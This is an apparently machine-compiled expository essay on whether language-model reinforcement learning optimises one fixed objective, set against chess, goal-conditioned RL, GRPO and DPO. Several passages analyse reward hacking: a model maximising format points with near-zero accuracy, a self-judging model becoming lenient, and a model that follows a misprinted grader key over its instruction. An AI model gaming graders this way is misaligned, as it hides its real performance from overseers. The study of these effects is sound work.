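# Whether language-model reinforcement learning is a single fixed objective over prompts and responses

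## Rewards in games and instructions in prompts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The method became well known through games such as backgammon, Go and chess. Developers of large language models now also use it to turn a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems.

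A chess program is trained to win at chess in every game it plays. A language model is also trained with a single reward rule, which scores a prompt and a response together, so it is not obvious that the two cases differ. They seem to differ because the language model's goal appears to change with the prompt, which might ask for a proof in one case and a limerick in the next.

### Chess as a reinforcement learning problem

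*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) matches the terms of chess to those of reinforcement learning. A board position is a *state*, a move is an *action*, the score of the final position is the *reward*, and a whole game is an *episode*. The agent chooses moves according to its *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In modern programs a neural network computes these probabilities, so training changes the policy by changing the network's weights.

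Since an episode can contain many rewards, the theory needs a way to add them up. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* from time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chess needs very little of this. Plaat sets $\gamma$ to 1 and the reward to zero at every position before the last, where a win brings +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The return of a game is then simply its result. Nobody knows the result in advance, so training pushes up the *expected return*, the average result over all the games that the policy might play.

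The rewards assigned to wins, draws and losses can change which policy is best. One policy might win 60 games in a hundred, draw 30 and lose 10, while another wins 55 and draws 45. The first wins more often, but if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, its expected return is only 0.50, against 0.55 for the second. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, maximised the probability of winning, while its successor AlphaZero maximised the expected outcome with draws included, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

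AlphaZero is a good example of an agent with a fixed goal, one that is the same in every episode and that nobody needs to state to the agent. It started with random play and learned chess from 44 million games against itself. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero's chess, states the general principle that a reinforcement learner is not told which actions to take and must discover which ones earn reward.

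The input to AlphaZero's chess network is a stack of 119 grids. They encode where each side's pieces are and recently were, which positions have recurred, whose turn it is, how many moves have been played, who may still castle, and how long the game has gone without progress. No grid specifies a goal, such as winning quickly or losing. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies of the system for chess, shogi and Go.

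AlphaZero's learned network never receives the goal as an input, but the program around it contains the scoring rule as fixed code. The program chooses moves by a look-ahead search, which applies the rules of chess to score any simulated game that reaches its end.

### The same method on a language model

Reinforcement learning for a language model starts from an already trained model rather than from random play. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, and often then train it on human demonstrations of good answers. The policy in reinforcement learning is the model's probability distribution over the next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a response $y$ gives $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces $y$ when the prompt is $x$.

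Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), boil the many published training algorithms down to one loop:

1. Sample some prompts from a collection.
2. Have the model generate several responses to each.
3. Have something outside the model label the responses as good or bad.
4. Adjust the weights using the prompts, responses and labels.

The *grader* is whatever does the labelling in the third step, and $r(x,y)$ is the score it gives. In the fourth step, the algorithm computes a small change to the weights that would make a sampled response more likely, then multiplies that change by a number that depends on the score.

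GRPO, a widely used algorithm, weights each response by comparing its score with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from the response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

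Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the quantity that such training tries to maximise as an average over prompts of the expected reward on each:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the prompts come. This $J$ is the *training objective*.

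Graders come in two main kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with an answer key or running tests on generated code. Either may capture what the developers want only imperfectly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes a ground-truth reward, which would define the intended objective exactly, from the proxy reward that developers use in $J$ because the ground-truth reward is hard to specify.

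For example, suppose training uses two equally common prompts, "give an odd number" and "give an even number", and the model can respond only with 3 or 4. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers at random has an expected reward of 0.5. So does a model that always answers 3, since it is right on only one of the two prompts. To reach 1, the model has to answer 3 to the first prompt and 4 to the second.

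In practice, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, to protect its fluency and keep it from exploiting flaws in the grader as much. GRPO also changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, its division by the standard deviation makes it approximately maximise the average of an increasing function of the chance of a correct answer (the arcsine of the square root), rather than $J$, the average of the chance itself. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise both.

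The starting point matters more here than it does in chess. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and gave nothing for near misses. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. With all-or-nothing scores, the algorithm can only strengthen responses that the model already gives occasionally, though partial credit for near misses can help a model overcome this limit. So much of how a trained model responds to an instruction may come from its earlier training on text, and the reward may only have selected it.

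### One reward, many instructions

AlphaZero's goal at chess never varies and isn't included in its network's input. A language model has an *instructed goal*, which the prompt states and which varies between episodes. In practice, making a chess network play to lose would require changing the scoring and retraining the network, whereas changing a word in the prompt is enough to make a language model switch from giving odd numbers to giving an even one, with no change to its weights.

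The prompt need not state everything the reward depends on. A bare equation only implies a request to solve it, and a grader may award points for things the prompt never mentions. Still, instructions vary between prompts, and the model's behaviour varies with them. This is a fair description of what people mean when they call a language model's goals open-ended.

The challenge to the contrast starts from the fact that the grader is fixed. In the odd-and-even case, the grader amounts to a table with four entries. It gives a reward of 1 for answering 3 to the odd prompt or 4 to the even prompt, and 0 for the other two combinations. These entries stay the same throughout training, but the row that applies changes from one episode to the next.

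In chess too, a player who attacks in one position and defends in another has the same goal in both. A prompt can be treated as a kind of position. Murphy does this for single-turn training, where the prompt is the only state, the whole response is the only action, and the episode then ends. Clay and colleagues give a finer-grained version, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each new token is an action. In both versions the instruction is part of the state, and $r(x,y)$ is a fixed function of state and action, just as the result of a chess game is.

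### What training optimises and what the model is after

This challenge is hard to dispute as an account of the quantity that training increases. But people who say that a language model pursues the goal in its prompt may mean something else, because "goal" can refer either to that quantity or to what the model tries to do when given a particular prompt.

Training optimises a formula such as $J$. The trained model's *motive* is its disposition to bring about certain outcomes, which shows in how its behaviour changes with its circumstances and beliefs. A full account of what training optimises could still leave the model's motive unknown.

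*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out an update rule in which the reward is a weight on a change to the model's parameters. The model takes in a prompt and produces tokens, and the score then goes to the learning algorithm, not to the model. Unless the prompt describes the grader, the model can reach the maximum of $J$ with no information about how the grading works except what the weight changes have left in its parameters.

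Random rewards make the gap clearer. If the grader assigns scores at random, every policy has the same expected reward, so $J$ gives no reason to prefer one to another. Training can still change the model in ways that could not be predicted from $J$ alone. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts can improve a model's mathematics, provided it already tends toward the right answers, because the answers it gives most often then receive most of the rewards.

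Practitioners often ignore the distinction, usually without harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says that "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant." It draws this lesson from a model that could not yet solve its problems but could earn easy points for putting an answer in a box. The model's formatting score rose to its maximum while its accuracy stayed near zero.

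That claim is true of training, since the measured score went up, but the two curves don't establish that it is true of the model. They could come from a model that only had a habit of boxing its answers, or from one that had worked out what the grader rewards and was trying to get that reward.

The same ambiguity appears in work on natural agents. In slides on what reward might correspond to in living creatures, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on the notion. Reward has to supply the signals that drive learning, and it also has to be what the agent tries to achieve. In the formula for $J$, $r(x,y)$ plainly supplies the learning signal. Whether it is also what the trained model tries to achieve depends on the model and can't be determined from the formula.

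Opinions on that question differ widely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists some of the predictions, including that powerful AI systems will value reward for its own sake, that they will have a mixture of context-dependent habits shaped by reward, or that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction has the same support, because any of these systems could behave in ways that training rewards. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the choice between them still matters because systems that behave almost identically in training can act very differently once in use.

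Suppose that two models both answer 3 to the odd prompt and 4 to the even one, so both have the maximum expected reward of 1. Each then receives a prompt that asks for an odd number but also says that, because of a misprint in the answer key, the grader will reward only 4. If one model still answers 3 and the other switches to 4, their motives differ even though their training scores were the same. AlphaZero's network has no input for this kind of information, which is one reason why motives are easier to investigate in a language model.

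## How an instruction becomes part of the state

Reinforcement learning researchers had a standard way to treat an instruction as part of the state long before anyone applied it to language models. They developed it for robots and maze-solving programs that receive a new target in each episode. The method turns a problem with many goals into an ordinary problem with one reward function, and a short proof shows that the best behaviour stays the same.

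### Folding the goal into the state

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

A goal-conditioned process adds a set of goals $\mathcal{G}$. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each episode begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. At every step the agent receives the current state and the goal, and its reward comes from a function $R_g$. On this description each goal $g$ has its own reward function, which fits the intuition that a language model has a different goal for each prompt.

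Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, give the conversion to an ordinary process. It makes three changes:

1. The new state is the pair $(s,g)$, the *augmented state*.
2. The $s$ part of the pair changes just as it did before, and the $g$ part never changes: $T^*((s',g)\,|\,(s,g),a) = T(s'|s,a)$, and a move to any other goal has probability zero.
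3. The new reward function takes the goal as part of its input: $R^*((s,g),a) = R(s,a,g)$, where $R(s,a,g)$ is another way of writing $R_g(s,a)$.

The result is a Markov decision process with a single reward function, $R^*$, which takes the goal as one of its inputs. Previously, the goal determined which reward function applied.

The same construction appears in work on robots that follow spoken-style commands, a case about halfway between a board game and a chatbot. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, train robot arms whose goal $g$ is a sentence such as "open the bottom drawer". The rest of the input is camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. An episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training objective averages the return over the goals:

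$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,g)\Big]$$

This is the language-model objective $J$ with many steps instead of one and with the instruction written separately from the rest of the input.

### Why the best policies coincide

The conversion leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. Take any policy $\pi(a|s,g)$ that uses both the state and the goal. The same probabilities also make up a policy for the converted problem, where the input is the pair $(s,g)$. Now start both problems from state $s_0$ with goal $g$. The first action has the same probability in both, because the policy is the same. The next state has the same probability too, because $T^*$ copies $T$ and leaves $g$ alone, and the rewards are equal by definition. Repeating this for each later step shows that every sequence of states, actions and rewards is equally likely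 in the two problems. So the expected returns are equal:

$$V^{*}_{\pi}\big((s_0,g)\big) = V^{\,g}_{\pi}(s_0)$$

The left side is the policy's expected return in the converted problem, and the right side is its expected return in the original problem with goal $g$. Since the two are equal for every policy, both problems rank policies in the same order and have the same best policies. Purves and colleagues conclude that any existing reinforcement learning algorithm will work on a problem with many goals.

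An episode that starts with one goal can never reach an augmented state that contains another. A policy that can act differently for each goal can therefore be optimal for all of them at once, and a policy that maximises the average return must be optimal for every goal that comes up in training. Maximising the average doesn't constrain how the policy acts when given a goal that never comes up.

The proof is about reward, and the reward may not match the instruction. Purves and colleagues therefore add the condition that the reward must *agree* with the goals for the best policy in the converted problem to achieve them, meaning that, for every goal, the actions that earn the most reward are exactly those that reach the goal in the fewest steps. A reward of −1 for every step that ends short of the goal and 0 for one that reaches it meets this condition. If a faulty grader gave 1 point for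 answering 4 to "give an odd number", the conversion would work just as well, but the best policy would answer 4.

### Policies that take the goal as an input

The idea of a policy that takes a goal as an input goes back at least to the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling. In *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), Kaelbling observed that existing algorithms could handle changing goals but did not use the special structure of such problems. Kaelbling's alternative stored an estimate of how many steps away each possible goal would be after each action. One use was for a delivery robot that people send to different places. In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling defined the policy for such a robot as a mapping from the current situation and the goal situation to an action.

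Kaelbling's method needed a table with an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal. That is feasible for a small grid, but nobody could list every instruction in ordinary language. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the modern version, in which a neural network takes the goal as an input and can handle goals that were not in its training data.

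A *value function* $V(s)$ estimates the long-term reward that an agent can expect from state $s$. Earlier systems that handled many goals learned a separate value function for each. Schaul and colleagues replaced these with one network, $V(s,g;\theta)$, which takes the goal $g$ as an input and uses the same weights $\theta$ for every goal. If the network also takes the action as an input, the agent can use it as a policy by choosing the action with the highest value for the given goal. Murphy traces the name *universal policy*, for a policy of the form $\pi(a|s,g)$, to Schaul and colleagues' paper.

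Schaul and colleagues tested the idea in small mazes, where each goal was a place to reach. When they trained the network on a random half of the possible goals, it gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, they trained it only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and its values still led to goals in the fourth.

The most direct of their designs joins the state and the goal into one long input, which is the augmented state in network form. Another processes the two separately and combines the results at the end. This second design also allowed a two-stage training method that learned about ten times faster than ordinary training in a small two-room maze. Whether a network receives its goal separately can therefore greatly affect learning, though it does not change which policy is best.

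### One table, read in two ways

For the two-prompt example, the entire reward function fits in a small table:

| Prompt | Reward for answering 3 | Reward for answering 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "give an odd number" | 1 | 0 |
| "give an even number" | 0 | 1 |

The table is one function $r(x,y)$ with four values. Its rows are also two functions of the response alone: $r_{\text{odd}}$, which rewards 3, and $r_{\text{even}}$, which rewards 4. Since $r_{\text{odd}}(y)$ is $r(x,y)$ with $x$ fixed at the odd prompt, and likewise for $r_{\text{even}}$, the two descriptions contain the same information and no calculation could favour one over the other.

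A policy can also be read either as a single policy or as a separate policy for each goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines a goal-conditioned policy as a single mapping that becomes an ordinary policy once someone fixes the goal. It constructs an optimal goal-conditioned policy for two goals by joining two policies, each optimal for one of the goals. Here, one simple policy always answers 3 and another always answers 4. Joining them gives a policy that answers 3 to the odd prompt and 4 to the even one.

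With equally common prompts, the training objective is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(3\,|\,\text{odd}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(4\,|\,\text{even})$$

The policy can set the two probabilities independently, so $J$ is highest when both equal 1. If nine prompts in ten ask for an odd number, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, but the best policy stays the same. It also doesn't change if the grader adds a per-prompt constant, such as 5 extra points for any answer to the odd-number prompt.

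All this depends on the policy receiving the prompt as input. A policy that doesn't receive it has to answer 3 with the same probability $q$ every time. If nine in ten prompts ask for an odd number, its average score is $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$, so it does best by always answering 3. If most prompts asked for an even number, it would do best by always answering 4.

A robot command or a maze target is usually given as a separate input from the state. A prompt to a language model often does not separate the goal from the situation. For example, someone who pastes in a program and writes "this crashes" gives the full situation but only implies the goal. The equivalence does not require separating them, because in single-turn training the whole prompt $x$ is already the state.

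Murphy describes a standard type of problem with this structure, the *contextual bandit*, in which an action earns a reward but does not affect which state comes next. In one of Murphy's examples, online advertising, the state is the web page someone is reading, the action is the advertisement the system displays, and the reward depends on both. Most people would say that such a system always has the same goal, getting clicks, and that different pages call for different advertisements. One could likewise say that a language model in training always aims for a high score and that different prompts call for different responses. The mathematics equally allows us to say that each prompt sets a new goal.

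### A game is the case with a single goal

Conversely, *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) points out that any Markov decision process can be made goal-conditioned by adding a set of goals. For ordinary chess, the set contains only "win", so every augmented state is a board position plus that label. Since the label never varies, it gives the policy no information. Schaul and colleagues likewise note that their networks reduce to conventional value functions when there is only one goal.

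A fixed goal can be treated as an instructed goal that never varies. Suppose AlphaZero's developers had added one more grid to its chess network's input and filled it with ones in every game, to stand for "play to win". The grid would have been useless to the network because it was always the same. Now suppose they had filled it with zeros in half the training games and, in those games, reversed the final score for both players, so that losing earned +1. The network would then have to learn both ordinary chess and a version in which each side tries to lose, and use the grid to choose between them. The pieces would move as before, and a single scoring rule would still apply, with the grid as one of its inputs.

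Chess is the less tidy of the two cases in one respect, because AlphaZero learned by playing itself. Its opponent's replies were part of the environment, and they changed as the network improved. The value of a given move therefore shifted during training, although the score for a finished game stayed the same.

### Information that only the grader has

So far the reward has been a function of the prompt and the response alone, and some graders do work this way. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist before training starts. If a prompt sets a number of bullet points, names a city to mention and bans a word, a response that meets two of these three requirements scores 2/3. The checklist is fixed during training, and a careful reader could work out everything on it from the prompt.

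Other graders depend on something outside the prompt. For mathematics, Dash and colleagues write the reward as $R(y,y^*)$, where $y^*$ is a reference answer available to the grader but not to the model. For programming, hidden tests take the place of the reference answer. If a collection contains the same programming problem twice with different tests, the same program can pass one copy and fail the other. A judging model also adds randomness. Dash and colleagues sample several verdicts on each checklist item and pass the item if enough are positive, but two gradings of the same text can still differ.

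If the grader uses information $z$ that the model lacks, the reward is $R(x,y,z)$. In the odd-and-even case, suppose that a fifth of the answer keys for the odd prompt are misprinted and accept only 4, and that nothing in the prompt reveals this. Answering 3 then earns a reward of 1 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so the reward is no longer a function of prompt and response alone.

The repair is to average the reward over the hidden information:

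$$\bar{r}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big]$$

The row for the odd prompt becomes 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 1 and 0. Putting this averaged reward into the training objective changes nothing:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z|x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\bar{r}(x,y)\big]$$

We can swap the two inner averages because the model produces $y$ from $x$ alone, so the response and the hidden information are independent given the prompt. The best policy still answers 3 to the odd prompt, though its average reward there is now only 0.8.

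Reinforcement learning has always allowed for this kind of randomness. In Kaelbling's formulation, the same action in the same situation may earn different rewards on different trials, as long as the distribution of those rewards doesn't change.

The repair fails if the model can access $z$. An agent that can open the test file can fit its program to the tests, so the tests belong in the state. If error messages reveal the tests a little at a time over a long task, the state has to include the history of the episode.

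It also relies on $J$ being a plain average of rewards. GRPO instead approximately maximises the arcsine average that Davis and Recht derived. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the key accepts the first 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. $J$ is highest when the model always gives the first answer. But the arcsine average is 0.628 for that policy and 0.636 for one that gives the first answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. So the averaged table determines the best policy for $J$, but not always for the quantity that a given algorithm increases.

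A reward can also depend on the model's other responses, and averaging doesn't help in that case. Suppose a developer wants the model to give different answers to the two prompts and doesn't care which prompt gets which. No table of four rewards can express this. If "3 then 4" and "4 then 3" both had the highest possible total, the four rewards would add up to twice that total. "3 then 3" and "4 then 4" use the same four rewards between them, so they would also have to reach the highest total, even though the developer wanted to rule them out.

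*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example with this structure from earlier work by Abel and colleagues. The paper proves that a single reward of the usual kind can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that adding the same event to the start of two possible histories never reverses the preference between them. The wish for different answers violates this axiom, because the better second answer is 4 after a first answer of 3, but 3 after a first answer of 4. Enlarging the state can fix the problem, in this case by including the earlier answer.

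### One training mix and one grader

The averaged reward depends on how often each value of $z$ accompanies a given prompt. If misprints affected 60% of the keys for the odd prompt, the row would become 0.4 and 0.6, and the best answer would switch from 3 to 4, even though the prompts, the responses and the grading rule $R(x,y,z)$ stayed the same. Changing how common each prompt is would not change the best answers. The averaged reward therefore depends on the training data as well as the grader, whereas in chess the rules alone determine the score of a finished game.

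With human feedback, the dependence arises earlier, when developers build the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants that asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content. The reward model's input doesn't include income, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which harms the students who need it.

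They also show that a reward model may not compute the average in the formula for $\bar{r}$. A model fitted directly to numerical ratings would converge on it. Developers usually fit reward models to choices between pairs of responses, however, and these converge on a different ranking, the *Borda count*, which orders responses by how often they would win a comparison with another response. (The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random.)

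Suppose 80% of the chatbot's users value other content at 1 and grant information at 0, while the remaining 20% value grant information at 10 and other content at 0. Grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 0.8, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to comparisons would score the other content higher. The model's rankings also depend on which alternatives the developers included in the comparisons.

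In one case that Siththaranjan and colleagues study, the hidden context is an instruction about which criterion to apply. In a public dataset from Anthropic, people judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data does not get the criterion as input, so the instruction cannot become part of the state. Adding a label for the criterion would restore the separate rows. Once developers have trained and frozen the reward model, it is an ordinary function of prompt and response, and the equivalence applies to the reinforcement learning that follows.

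Some training methods keep changing the grader throughout training. Dash and colleagues used one model, with a single set of weights, both to write responses and to judge them. The model could increase its reward either by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge. Without safeguards, its measured reward rose while its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the judge's drift towards approving almost everything. They stabilised training by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising indiscriminate approval. We can still write an objective for such training, but its reward is $R(x,y;\theta)$, so the reward for a given prompt and response can change whenever the weights do.

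### The argument in four steps

The case against a deep contrast between games and language models can now be set out in order:

1. The reward in chess training and the reward in language-model training are each a single function of state and action.
2. So both are the same formal kind of problem, the maximisation of expected return under one reward function.
3. So the contrast between fixed and instructed goals concerns only how one represents the state.
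4. So the contrast implies no difference in motive between the trained systems.

The rules of chess make the first step true. For single-turn training of a language model, the first step provably holds when the grader does not change with the model's weights, any hidden information has a stable distribution for each prompt, and the model has no access to that information.

The equality of returns proves that the second step follows from the first, but the conclusion is weak. Adding a task label to the state would also combine chess and tax advice into one problem, so two activities can be the same formal kind of problem and have very little else in common.

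Step 3 is correct about the training objective, but its "only" needs more support if the contrast also covers what a network has to learn. A chess network can ignore a goal label that never changes, whereas a language model that ignored its instructions would lose most of its reward.

On one of its two possible readings, step 4 means that the trained systems have the same kind of motive. That would require the further premise that systems trained on the same formal kind of objective end up with the same kind of motive. The earlier example of a prompt that discloses a misprint counts against this premise, because the two models in that example had different motives despite identical training scores.

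The fourth step might instead make only the weaker claim that the contrast gives no reason to expect a difference in motive. This still assumes that training a network to read its goal from the input does not tend to give it different motives from training it with one constant goal. Whether that is true depends on how networks learn. The proof that the best policies coincide does not cover this, because it compares only the returns of policies.

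## Whether training on many prompts is one problem or many

The training objective $J$ is a single number, but it is an average over prompts, and an average can combine unrelated quantities. In language-model training, how far the prompts are separate problems depends on whether a response affects which prompts come later, and on whether the model can change its behaviour on one prompt without changing it on others.

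### When the objective splits

Grouping the terms of $J$ by prompt gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\,J_x(\pi), \qquad J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)$$

where $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ comes up and $J_x$ is the expected reward on that prompt. Suppose that developers draw prompts from a fixed collection, so that $\mathcal{D}(x)$ doesn't depend on what the model writes. Suppose also that the policy is *unrestricted*: its probabilities for one prompt can take any values, whatever they are for the others. A table with a separate row of probabilities for each prompt would be a policy of this kind.

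Changing the row for prompt $x$ then changes only the $J_x$ term of $J$. So, as with the goals in a goal-conditioned problem, a policy maximises $J$ exactly when it maximises $J_x$ for every training prompt. In principle, a developer could train a million models on one prompt each, in any order, and send each prompt to its own model. Together, the models would score as well on $J$ as any single model could.

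*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) describes each reasoning problem in training as creating its own Markov decision process with its own reward function. This is the many-goals reading of the reward table, and it has a practical meaning here because the problems can be solved separately.

Chess doesn't split in this way, because each move helps determine which positions come next. Suppose a position has two legal moves. One leads to a certain draw, worth 0. The other leads to a sharp position where the right continuation wins, worth 1, and anything else loses, worth $-1$. If the policy finds the right continuation with probability $q$, the sharp move is worth $q - (1-q) = 2q-1$, which beats the draw only if $q$ is above one half. The better move in the first position therefore depends on how the policy plays in the second. A perfect player should choose the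 sharp move, but working that out requires solving the later position first.

### Points that every response receives

Because the problems are separate, rewards don't have to be comparable across prompts. Suppose the grader adds a constant $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$. This adds the average of $f(x)$ over prompts to every policy's $J$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

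The constant also has no effect on the average update. The update for a response is its reward multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the change in the weights that would make the response more likely. The constant's contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = f(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y|x) = f(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

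The first step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. Adding the same reward to every response pushes each one's probability up, but the probabilities can't all rise at once.

Suppose 3 and 4 are equally likely answers to the odd-number prompt, and one weight controls the odds between them. Increasing that weight raises the log-probability of 3 at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of 4 at the same rate. If the reward is 1 for 3 and 0 for 4, the two possible updates are $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $0 \times (-0.5) = 0$, which average 0.25. With 5 extra points for any answer, they become $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ and $5 \times (-0.5) = -2.5$. The average is still 0.25, but the individual updates are much larger, and the one for 4 points the wrong way. So a constant can slow training by adding noise, even though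 it doesn't change the goal. GRPO avoids this noise because it subtracts the group's average score, which contains the same constant.

The result survives the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty, the objective for each prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers compute the penalty prompt by prompt, so the objective still splits. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its solution:

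$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gives 3 and 4 equal chances and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy answers 3 to the odd prompt about 88% of the time. If the starting model gives 3 a 1% chance, the best policy raises that to only about 7%. Adding 5 points to both answers multiplies both terms and $Z(x)$ by $e^{10}$, so the $e^{10}$ cancels.

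This formula assumes an unrestricted policy. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explicitly requires a policy flexible enough to be treated as an arbitrary function. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition by analysing one prompt at a time and giving every possible response its own adjustable score.

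Fitting a reward model to human comparisons leaves the constant $f(x)$ undetermined. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by some $f(x)$. They show that equivalent functions predict the same human choices and have the same best policy under the penalised objective. Their training method, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, fixes the constant by convention so that $Z(x)$ equals 1 on every prompt.

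Suppose that one reward model scores replies to joke requests at about 8 and replies to tax questions at about 2, while another does the reverse. If they agree on the differences between replies to the same prompt, the same policy is best under both. The "single objective" therefore doesn't determine which prompts are better to receive. In chess, the difference in value between won and lost positions makes some moves better than others. A language model's reward can play a similar role only if its responses influence later prompts, and in that case constants added to the reward can also affect which policy is best.

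### What common algorithms average

GRPO's arcsine objective is one case of a more general result. For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht show that several common algorithms maximise an average of the form

$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(p_\theta(x))\big]$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derived the same function for GRPO independently.

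The oldest of these algorithms, REINFORCE, weights every correct response equally, which gives $h(p) = p$, the chance of success. Rejection sampling discards the wrong responses and averages the update over the correct ones, so a lone correct response determines the whole update for its prompt. This gives approximately $h(p) = \log p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ when groups are large.

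The slope $h'(p)$ measures how much the objective gains from a small rise in the chance of success:

| Algorithm | $h(p)$ | Weight $h'(p)$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.1$ | At $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

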